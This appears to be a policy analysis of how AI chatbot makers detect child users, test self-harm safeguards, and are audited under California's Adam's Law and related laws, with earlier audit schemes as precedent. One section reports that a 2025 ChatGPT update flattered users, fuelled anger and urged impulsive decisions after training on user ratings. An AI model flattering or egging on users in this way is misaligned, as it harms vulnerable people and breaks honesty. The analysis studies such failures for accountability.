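| Child's age | After one clear statement of age | After one hint | After six hints in the same chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

In the longer chats, accuracy rose to 99% once the child had started stating an age. But when chats contained six hints about an 11-year-old's age, only 1 of 15 produced a correct guess. Separating 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds will presumably be even harder for a detector.

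None of the chatbots blocked the user in any of the 720 child sessions, although they correctly guessed that the user was a child in about 400 of them. In two sessions, a chatbot suggested having a trusted adult nearby or talking to one about big questions. Repeated scenarios are less of a worry here than in the self-harm test because the result was the same for every chatbot, age and type of message.

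Figueira and colleagues conclude that the companies were contradicting their own policies, but the wording of those policies gives the companies some room to disagree. OpenAI wrote, "We do not knowingly collect Personal Data from children under 13." Perplexity promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to delete a child's data once it became aware of having it. A company could argue that a chatbot's guess isn't the company's knowledge, but that argument is weak when a user has typed "i am 9 years old". Under FTC guidance, a child's announcement of her age can count as actual knowledge in some circumstances. Still, these policies are vague as promises to parents, because outsiders can't easily establish what a company knew.

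The study's other accusation is less convincing. The chatbots were more willing to guess the ages of teenagers and adults than of children, and sometimes used childish language with a user they said was older. Figueira and colleagues suggest that this may be "willful ignorance", but a chatbot that assumes its user is a teenager or an adult unless told otherwise would produce much the same pattern. In one session, ChatGPT worked out from a 2020 birthday that the user was 5, then insisted that the user was 16 "because it's 2026". That could equally be evasion or an arithmetic mistake.

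The study is also a limited test of age detection. The researchers used scripted text, and no real children took part. They worked logged out, in a new private browser window each time, because creating an account for every session would have been impractical. A company's account-based detector therefore had no history to examine and no account to switch to a teenage version. The sessions also tested the age limit of 13, while the invented company's commitment depends on recognising 13- to 17-year-olds.

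To show that blocking was possible, the team gave one of Google's models written instructions to estimate the user's age and end the chat if it was confident that the user was under 13. The chatbot stopped 59 of 60 sessions in which a child stated an age in a single message, but only 6 of 72 sessions with a single hint, and all 6 involved a 5-year-old. So a company can act on a clear statement of age without new technology. The experiment provides weaker evidence about wrongly blocked users, because it included only 66 teenage and adult sessions. Even if none of those had been wrongly blocked, the error rate could still be as high as 4.5% by the rule of three, which would be intolerable in a product with a billion users.

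The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for a week with about 1,000 prompts, using logged-in accounts. Several accounts were registered to 19-year-olds, and none of these moved to the teenage version. The sample size for that result is the number of accounts, not the number of prompts. If there were five accounts and the detector missed all five, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at least 55% of accounts like these within a week. That would still be a poor result, but a much less precise one than readers might expect from 1,000 prompts.

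### The error rates companies don't publish

OpenAI began rolling out its age detector in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the account's age, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner gave. If the estimate is uncertain, the system defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system "is not perfect" but gives no error rates.

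The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the detector had at times mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. Together, these figures suggest that 12 million minors would be treated as adults, but this is probably too high, because teenagers who give their real age get the protections whatever the detector predicts. In the million-user example, a miss rate of 12% would raise the failure rate that minors face from 0.59% to 0.69%.

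The 12% is hard to judge without knowing what share of adults the system mistook for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in teen mode, but complaints like these can't show how often that happens.

Adults in that position can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document. Estimating age from a face also produces errors. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of six programs that estimate age from photographs. The best program's average error was 3.1 years on one set of photographs, down from 4.3 years for the best program NIST tested on the same set in 2014. An error of that size hardly matters when checking whether a 40-year-old is an adult, but it can easily cause a 16-year-old to be classified as 18 or older.

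A company could test its own age detector without much difficulty by recruiting 1,000 teenagers whose parents have confirmed their ages, hiding their stated ages from the detector, and counting how many it classifies as adults. A miss rate near 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Repeating the test with adults would give the false-alarm rate. Teenagers who volunteer with their parents probably behave differently from those who lie about their age, so the real miss rate could be higher. Parents would still learn more from an optimistic figure than from being told the detector is "not perfect".

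### The privacy cost of catching more teenagers

A better detector usually needs more information about everyone. OpenAI's detector uses the general topics people discuss and the times of day they are active, and it must analyze adults' activity as well to find the teenagers. In the million-user example, 45,000 adults would have to accept a restricted product or hand over a selfie or an identity document. TechRadar found that some users objected to this as an invasion of privacy.

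When OpenAI announced its age prediction system in September 2025, it called identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. It has limited the loss of privacy in some ways. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Adults who verify their age are also exempt from further age prediction. But users have to trust both companies to do as they say, and some adults have no suitable document or don't want to link their name to conversations about their health.

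For some harms, the company can protect undetected teenagers without learning anything more about its users. If the invented company cut the adult version's failure rate on self-harm from 5% to 1%, the failure rate for minors would fall from 0.59% to 0.19%, about the same as if it raised the detector's catch rate to 98%. Few adults would object to that change, but many more would object to losing romantic role-play or frank talk about sex, so for those subjects the company still has to work out who is under 18.

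## Independent audits with access to company records

An auditor with access to the hypothetical company's records could ask how many teenagers its software mistakes for adults, which an outside tester can't find out. Several other kinds of evidence also exist only in those records.

- Conversation logs. The AI grader from the earlier example would flag about 2,090 of the 200,000 conversations about self-harm that teenagers had with the chatbot in a month. Clinicians who read those would find roughly 90 of the 100 real failures. An outside tester would have to hold about 180,000 conversations to see as many.
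- Internal tests. The company may have run its safety test ten times and published the one result that passed. An auditor can ask for all ten.
- Incident records. These cover complaints from parents, cases that staff escalated, and how long the company took to act on them.
- Changes to the model. An auditor can check whether an update the company called minor altered the filters on teenage accounts, and whether a tester's published scenarios ended up in the training data.

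The logs are the most useful of these and the most intrusive to read. Some of the teenagers behind those 2,090 conversations will have told nobody else what they told the chatbot. The company can remove names and have the auditor read the logs on its premises, but a long chat may still identify its author. A smaller sample would expose fewer teenagers but give a less precise answer.

Auditors with the same access can do two different jobs. In a controls audit, they check whether a company has and follows the policies and procedures it claims to have. In an outcome test, they check what the product does when people use it. Suppose the invented company's policy is that two clinicians must approve every release. An auditor picks 20 releases, finds 40 signatures and reports that the control works. The chatbot could still fail in 1 of every 100 conversations about self-harm, perhaps because the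 clinicians reviewed only short chats.

A controls audit does have one advantage over an outcome test, which covers only the version the tester used. The audit gives some idea of whether the company would notice if the next version were worse.

### The audit clause of Adam's Law

California has chosen a controls audit. Under the signed text on GovBuddy, a child safety audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that a company needs to comply with Adam's Law. The company must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out later, and another every two years after that.

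A company also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The company writes that assessment, so in practice it decides whether the extra audit is necessary. It could argue either way about a model like OpenAI's August 2026 one, which did worse in long simulated conversations but not with live users.

The auditor reports on whether the company has established policies to comply with the law and has followed them. The report must describe the safeguards, any material departures from the law, and the staff responsible. It must also document the testing done to check whether the safeguards work. The auditor doesn't have to run any tests, and the clause sets no maximum failure rate.

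The company must give the auditor all the documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit. It can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read everything on site. The clause doesn't mention conversation logs or direct access to the chatbot, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue that it counts as necessary documentation.

Few people will see the full report. Within 30 business days of receiving it, the company sends the state attorney general a summary. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the company posts a "high-level summary" on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law doesn't define, and the company may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why.

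This is somewhat circular, because the attorney general needs a reason to see the report, which may contain the best evidence of a problem. But the summary must cover material departures from the law, so an honest summary could provide that reason. Complaints could also provide it, and the attorney general must set up a public channel for them by January 1, 2028.

Companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit clause until 2032, but the rest of the law still applies to them. In May 2026, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Most of these apps probably earn far less than $500 million, so the first audits will mostly cover a few very large companies.

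### How the clause changed between spring and September

The drafts were stricter than the final law. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysed a version that differed from the final law on nearly every point about who would have access to which information.

| | Spring 2026 drafts | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before riskier modifications |
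| Rules for auditors | The attorney general would set eligibility and independence standards | A separate statute, AB 1405, sets them |
| Full report | Sent to the attorney general every time | Available to the attorney general for cause |
| Researchers | Could get audit material under confidentiality agreements | No access |
| Public | A yearly report by the attorney general, summarising each audit | A high-level summary posted by the company |

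The June 25 draft still included annual audits, so the legislature made most of these changes in the last two months of the session.

Industry had asked for several of them. In a June letter on AB 2023, the Assembly's nearly identical bill, CalChamber (2026) wrote that there were few qualified auditors and no widely accepted standards for auditing AI. It argued that audits work best against clear, objective standards, but the bill would have auditors judge things like emotional harm, on which even career researchers disagree. It also warned that reports could reveal trade secrets to competitors and weak points to attackers. It wanted the attorney general to request audit material only when investigating a company, and the "for cause" rule comes close to that. CalChamber did not get its main request, to replace routine audits with audits of companies already under suspicion.

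The drafts would also have cost the state money. The appropriations committee expected significant one-time costs for writing the audit regulations and "major" annual costs for the public report. The final law requires neither the regulations nor the report.

Supporters of the drafts argued that the public had little reason to trust companies' own assessments. Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* called for audits because the companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework". The attorneys general of 42 states and territories had already asked AI companies to accept third-party audits that regulators could review. The attorneys general also wanted outsiders to be able to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

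The industry's point about standards is good, but it supports specific rules more than it supports fewer audits. An auditor can check whether a chatbot failed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations, but can't say much about whether it causes "severe" emotional harm. There is a strong argument for keeping details of how filters work secret, since they could help people get round the filters. The argument is weak for failure counts, which are almost no use to an attacker.

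OpenAI was also willing to accept more disclosure than the law now requires. In January 2026, it and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would have required companies to submit their audit reports to the state. Critics said the measure had loopholes of its own, and its sponsors dropped it in favour of legislation. Still, the maker of the most popular chatbot proposed filing the full report, which makes it hard to argue that doing so is unworkable.

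### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit clause. The second applies if AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, a day before he signed Adam's Law. AB 1405 should take effect on January 1, like most California statutes signed that year, so the second version should apply.

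The two versions set the same schedule and the same rules on who sees the report. The first also has rules on auditor independence. A company couldn't hire an auditor with a financial interest in it, or make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would have to disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and sign the report under penalty of perjury. The second omits these requirements, presumably because AB 1405 covers many of the same issues.

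The California statute *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the AI audits that state law requires, and they must follow several rules.

- They can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
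- They can't audit their own work, such as a safety system they designed for the company.
- Nobody on the audit may seek a job with the company while it is under way, or have worked there on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
- They must state the limitations of the audit, including any records or systems they could not get access to.

The last rule improves on Adam's Law. If the company refuses to show its conversation logs, the auditor must record that they were withheld, though the public may never read that record.

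Other parts of the law are weaker than they could have been. A draft reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient. It also replaces the signature under penalty of perjury with a signed statement that the audit followed the rules. Licensed accountants can meet most of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

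The dates also leave a gap. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, but auditors don't have to register until that day, and AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors. A company that commissions its audit in 2028 could therefore use an unregistered auditor who is subject to neither the old independence rules nor the new ones. The law would still require an "independent third-party auditor" but wouldn't define "independent". The state could close most of this gap by opening the registry early, if auditors chose to join.

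It is less clear whether there will be enough auditors. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's main trade group, raised the shortage of auditors and the lack of standards in 2025. In California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), committee staff replied that auditing firms had appeared once New York City required audits of AI hiring tools in 2021. That is some evidence that firms will start offering audits when the law requires them. But those audits compare a hiring tool's selection rates across groups, which is a much narrower job than judging a chatbot's behaviour with teenagers.

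### Verification organizations and the federal bill

Newsom signed a second auditing law, SB 813, the same day. It creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organization. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes this as an auditor that the state has designated as expert both in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the "metrics and methodologies" for doing so. This is the closest thing in California law to a body for outcome testing, because choosing a metric means deciding what to count.

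The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designation. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A verification organization may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each year the organization must report any funding changes that affect its independence.

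No company has to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". The main legal incentive for a company is that an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm from its AI. A careful company can therefore show the audit to a jury, but the audit does not give it immunity.

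A more ambitious earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum standards, based on what the law requires, and advanced standards for companies that went well beyond it, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Virginia had enacted a law on independent verification organizations that April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), although the senator's office called California's law the first of its kind in the nation.

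Both California laws mostly lay the groundwork for audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". 2028 looks more likely for companion chatbots, given the deadlines.

A related U.S. Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act*, would require independent audits of AI chatbots nationwide. Senators John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, wrote the bill, which is not law. It covers most general-purpose chatbots, so companies couldn't avoid it by arguing that their product isn't a companion. It also keeps the yearly risk assessment that California dropped, and would require that assessment to consider data from actual use. Companies would have to look at their own logs to comply, which would give auditors better evidence than a policy document. The bill also describes which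 researchers could qualify under it and has the FTC judge whether their purpose is legitimate.

### What earlier audits caught and missed

Regulators have relied on paid outside reviewers before, and the results were mixed.

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required an independent assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. Yet in December 2015 Facebook had learned from a newspaper that a researcher's quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it.

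PwC checked Facebook's controls against a privacy program that Facebook had described, and did not set out to discover what app developers did with the data they took. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had given developers the data while requiring little more than that they agree to its policies, and that it had enforced those policies unevenly. An assessor could have found a written policy, a team to enforce it and a record of enforcement, and still missed these problems.

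A regulator's approval of the assessor was not enough under the 2012 order, which let the FTC reject Facebook's choice. The new order in 2019, when Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty, requires assessors to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and forbids them from relying mainly on what managers tell them. Adam's Law contains no such rule. Like the 2012 order after Facebook's first assessment, it also requires reports to be handed over only on request.

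TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites, including children's sites, displayed to reassure visitors. It told the public that it rechecked every site each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Visitors couldn't have noticed, because the seal looked the same whether or not anyone had checked the site that year. The websites had little reason to complain, since they were paying for the seal. A public list with the date of each site's last check would have quickly exposed the missed checks.

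The most developed system is in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gets access to data, documents and premises, and must give an opinion, which may be negative, on whether the platform met each duty. The platform then publishes the report, with confidential parts removed, and explains what it will do about any failings.

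The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors could readily check duties such as having a working complaints system or publishing certain data. They had more trouble with the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to minors, because nobody had settled how much risk was too much. They could confirm that a platform had written a risk assessment more easily than they could judge whether children were safer. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones readers most wanted to know about. CalChamber cites the European audits as a warning, saying companies have reported high costs, too few auditors and a continuous cycle of audits. A shortage of auditors is plausible in a new field, but it should ease as more firms enter.

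| Scheme | Who chose the checker | Who paid | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2012 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | Redacted reports, released under freedom-of-information law |
| TRUSTe | The website | The website | The seal |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The report, with redactions, and the platform's response |
| Adam's Law | The company | The company | The company's high-level summary |

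In every row, the company being checked chose and paid the checker. That doesn't prove the checkers were dishonest, and accountants have worked this way for a century. But an auditor who wants to be hired again in two years has an incentive to avoid harsh findings, and rules against owning shares in the client don't remove that incentive.

A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and three other economists gives good evidence that a different arrangement would help. They ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories went on to pollute less. California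 could copy this by collecting a fee from each company and assigning auditors from its registry, although a small registry would limit the choice. The method also depends on findings that can be rechecked, and a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions or rerun 3,000 conversations much more easily than it can repeat a judgement that a policy was adequate.

### An audit of the self-harm commitment

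The invented company's self-harm commitment calls for an outside test before each substantial modification. To check it, an auditor would need to do most of the following.

| What the audit would contain | Does California's clause require it? |
|---|---|
| A list of every update since the last audit, matched to a test report for each substantial one | In part. The auditor checks whether the company followed its policies, but needn't list updates |
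| Every test the company ran, including the failures and reruns | In part. The report documents the testing of safeguards, but the clause doesn't say all of it |
| Confirmation that testers used the same model, filters and instructions that teenagers get | No |
| A new test on hidden scenarios, with its size and the number of failures allowed fixed in advance | No |
| The scoring rules, with a second team rescoring a sample | No |
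| A sample of real conversations on under-18 accounts, read under privacy safeguards | No |
| The share of teenagers whom the company mistakes for adults | No. The auditor covers age-assurance policies, but no error rate |
| Complaints about self-harm, and what the company did about them | In part. The company needs a reporting channel, but the auditor needn't count the reports |
| A verdict on the threshold of 1 in 1,000 | No. The law has no threshold |
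| A statement of what the auditor could not see | Yes, under AB 1405, if the auditor is registered |

The new test would probably cost the most, but it would be the hardest to fake. The items in the first two rows would cost much less. If the list shows eight substantial updates in two years and the company can produce only five test reports, it has broken its commitment three times, whatever the chatbot's failure rate.

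The row on age detection belongs in the audit even though it goes beyond the commitment's wording. Most of the failures that minors encounter may happen in the adult version, and counting those failures requires the company's records.

California's clause sets a minimum, and a company can ask for more. The invented company could write all ten rows into the auditor's contract, and from 2028 it might be able to hire a state-designated verification organization for the testing. It would also have to decide how much to publish. A summary stating that the company "has established and followed policies to reduce the risk of self-harm content" would probably satisfy the law. A parent would learn more from a summary stating that the auditor held 10,500 new conversations, found four failures against a limit of five, and was refused access to the logs from adult accounts.

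## Keeping the claim accurate after release

An audit that finds four failures in 10,500 conversations describes the version the auditor tested. The company may replace that version a month later and keep advertising the old result.

OpenAI ran the same difficult simulated conversations about self-harm on several 2026 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of messages that followed OpenAI's rules was 83.9% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, 85.2% after an update in May, 96.7% after one in June and 90.1% for the main model that replaced it in August. If OpenAI had used the June result to advertise "at least 95%", the claim would have been false within about six weeks.

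A claim can also become false even if the product doesn't change. Teenagers may invent slang that the filters don't recognise, or the company may start selling the chatbot in a country whose language it never tested.

### A log for the invented chatbot

The first step is to attach each claim to a date and an exact version. A product name isn't enough because it can cover several versions. In August 2026, OpenAI was running two versions of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, one in ChatGPT and an older one in its coding tool. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features, not a separate model. The invented company should give every combination of model, filters and instructions its own number and display it in the app, so that testers can record what they tested.

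The company then keeps a public log, which might look like this after a few months.

| Date | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Version 1 passed the outside test, with four failures in 10,500 conversations | Published the claim with the date, version and result |
| April 12 | Engineers rewrote the instructions to make the chatbot friendlier | Ran a short comparison, found no significant change and published the result |
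| June 3 | A new model failed 18% of a set of hard scenarios, up from 10% | Held the model back |
| July 9 | Three parents reported replies that went along with a slang term for cutting | Found more cases in live conversations, suspended the claim and ordered a new outside test |
| July 20 | The test reached its sixth failure, one over the limit | Withdrew the claim, told parents with linked accounts and published the failed result |

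The log has to include the bad results, or readers can't tell a product that always passes from one whose failures the company left out. Withdrawing a claim means removing it from the company's website, the app store listing, the advertisements and any material sent to schools.

### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

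The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

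A side-by-side test of the old and new versions for flattery would probably have caught this. A tester could write 200 messages in which the user is about to make a mistake, such as stopping a medication without telling the doctor, and count how often each version approves. That would be enough messages to clearly show an increase from 5% to 15%. Some conversations should be long and have memory switched on, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

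The invented company's self-harm test could easily have missed the problem, because a chatbot can refuse to explain cutting and still tell an angry 15-year-old that she is right to run away. A retest therefore has to cover behaviour that the engineers didn't mean to change.

Live monitoring would not have given much warning at the time. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. However, according to the copy of the article on the MIT Media Lab's site, users were already emailing executives in March about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT.

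OpenAI promised afterwards to announce even subtle updates and to test for flattery before each launch. It also said it would block a launch over signs of bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (An A/B test compares two versions by giving them to different groups of users.) In August 2026 it released a model despite the drop in its score on simulated self-harm conversations, after live experiments had shown no such decline. The promise looks like it was meant for this situation. But nobody can show that OpenAI broke it, because the company had never said how large a decline would block a launch, and the new score was still better than May's.

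### Which changes should trigger a retest

Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before a company releases a "substantial modification", which the text on GovBuddy defines as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". But a company often has to test an update to find out whether performance has changed, and the law only requires it to assess updates that meet this definition. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. A company with that expectation could honestly call the update minor and skip the assessment.

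A fixed list of changes that require retesting would be easier to enforce, but a good list is hard to write. A new model belongs on it, and any edit to the chatbot's instructions arguably does too, since one sentence can alter every reply. But companies edit instructions often, and if each edit required 10,500 test conversations, they would put off small safety fixes as well as risky changes.

The invented company could solve most of this with two tests. It would run a short test comparing every change that reaches teenage accounts with the previous version, and a significant decline or a new model would trigger the full outside test. The short test should use hard scenarios. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 500 ordinary conversations produce an average of 0.5 failures, and doubling the rate would raise that only to 1, which is too small a change to detect. If the old version fails 10% of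 500 hard scenarios, a rise to 18% is easy to detect. OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests are useful for the same reason.

Urgent repairs should not have to wait for a full test. OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night without one. The invented company could make an exception for such repairs if it logs them and tests them within a week.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for AI medical devices. A maker can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

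The company should also retest after six months without a product change, when it opens the chatbot to a new language or age group, or when complaints rise.

### What companies publish from live use

Pre-release tests use selected conversations, while live monitoring covers the ones people have with the released product. Monitoring can therefore detect changes in users' behaviour as well as in the model's, as OpenAI has pointed out.

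The best-known figures from live use are OpenAI's from October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that the last two shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The groups overlap, so the three figures can't be added together.

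To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to identifying conversations with people in distress, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to look for matches in real traffic. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later estimates might not be comparable with these. It did not give the detector's error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000 as suicidal, false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15% estimate.

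OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in live conversations about self-harm and suicide. But it didn't publish the rates before and after, so the fall could have been from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new estimate of the number of users at risk since then. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, described new tests that simulate long conversations, but did not update the 0.15% share. It put weekly users at more than 900 million, so the same share would have meant about 1.35 million people a week. For GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content on a realistic mix of user traffic with identities removed. This is closer to what parents need, though it covers users of all ages. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported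 that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% in its tests, but again did not give the starting rate.

The first figures on ChatGPT for Teens came out on October 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced "early progress" in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about typical use but doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend. If 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported, 2% could be as many as two million people.

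OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, adds that OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working. It might be, but many chats would have ended in that time without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group of teenagers and comparing them with those who receive it.

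None of these figures is a failure rate for teenagers. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other things outsiders can't find out:

- how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age
- how many families have linked their accounts
- how long alerts take to reach parents
- how often the system fails to send an alert it should have sent

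OpenAI could publish all of these as totals without revealing anyone's chats, although measuring the first and last would require special tests. It could probably also estimate how often failures occur in live use, since it has described using AI judges to look for misbehaviour across millions of conversations, including problems that users seemed not to notice.

### Monitoring and privacy

Automated monitoring isn't enough when failures are rare. In a normal month, the invented company's AI grader flags about 2,090 conversations about self-harm, of which about 90 are real failures. If the failure rate doubled, the grader would flag about 2,180, only 4% more, so the company would probably miss the change unless people read the conversations.

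Reading users' chats is intrusive and slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. One woman likened the work to reading people's diaries. Teenagers might also stop asking for help if they know that a stranger or a parent may see what they write.

A company has to invade users' privacy less to measure a failure rate than to help a particular user. Reviewers measuring the rate can read a random sample of conversations with names removed. If they read 400 of the 2,090 flagged conversations, they would find about 17 failures, and their estimate could be off by half. But to help a particular teenager, somebody has to know which account is hers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a review that also identifies users, in which the chats of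 people who seem to be planning to hurt others go to a small team that can ban accounts.

Adam's Law generally favours keeping evidence. Once a company has alerted a parent to an imminent threat of self-harm, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time. The same applies if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. A family or an investigator could then use these records to see what the chatbot said. But a 14-year-old who recovers can't have those conversations erased until she is at least 17.

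### Reporting a failure

From July 1, 2027, Adam's Law requires each company that lets children use its companion chatbot to provide a public way for third parties to report child-safety incidents. Parents, teachers or researchers could use it. A separate attorney general's complaints channel, due by January 1, 2028, will let consumers complain without relying on the company.

The law doesn't require the company to answer reports, publish how many it receives or pass them to the attorney general, and it doesn't require the attorney general to publish complaints. So ten families could report the same fault without learning of one another. For car seats, the US road-safety regulator puts owners' complaints in a searchable public database. The invented company could similarly publish the date, version and topic of each report, whether it confirmed the fault, and how long the fix took. A good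 report would include the transcript and the age on the account, because the company may not be able to reproduce the failure without them.

### Researchers and testers

Since October 2025, researchers in Europe have been able to apply under the Digital Services Act for internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to minors. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator vets them, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. The platform can ask for changes to the request on grounds such as security or trade secrets.

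These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the 45 million threshold, but in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate the service. The Commission has enforced researchers' rights against X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

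Outside testers usually have no such rights and can work only as long as the company tolerates them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy who were studying political advertising with volunteers' help. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. The same centre later helped test Instagram's safety tools. A chatbot company could ban testers simply because an account that asks about suicide fifty times looks like misuse.

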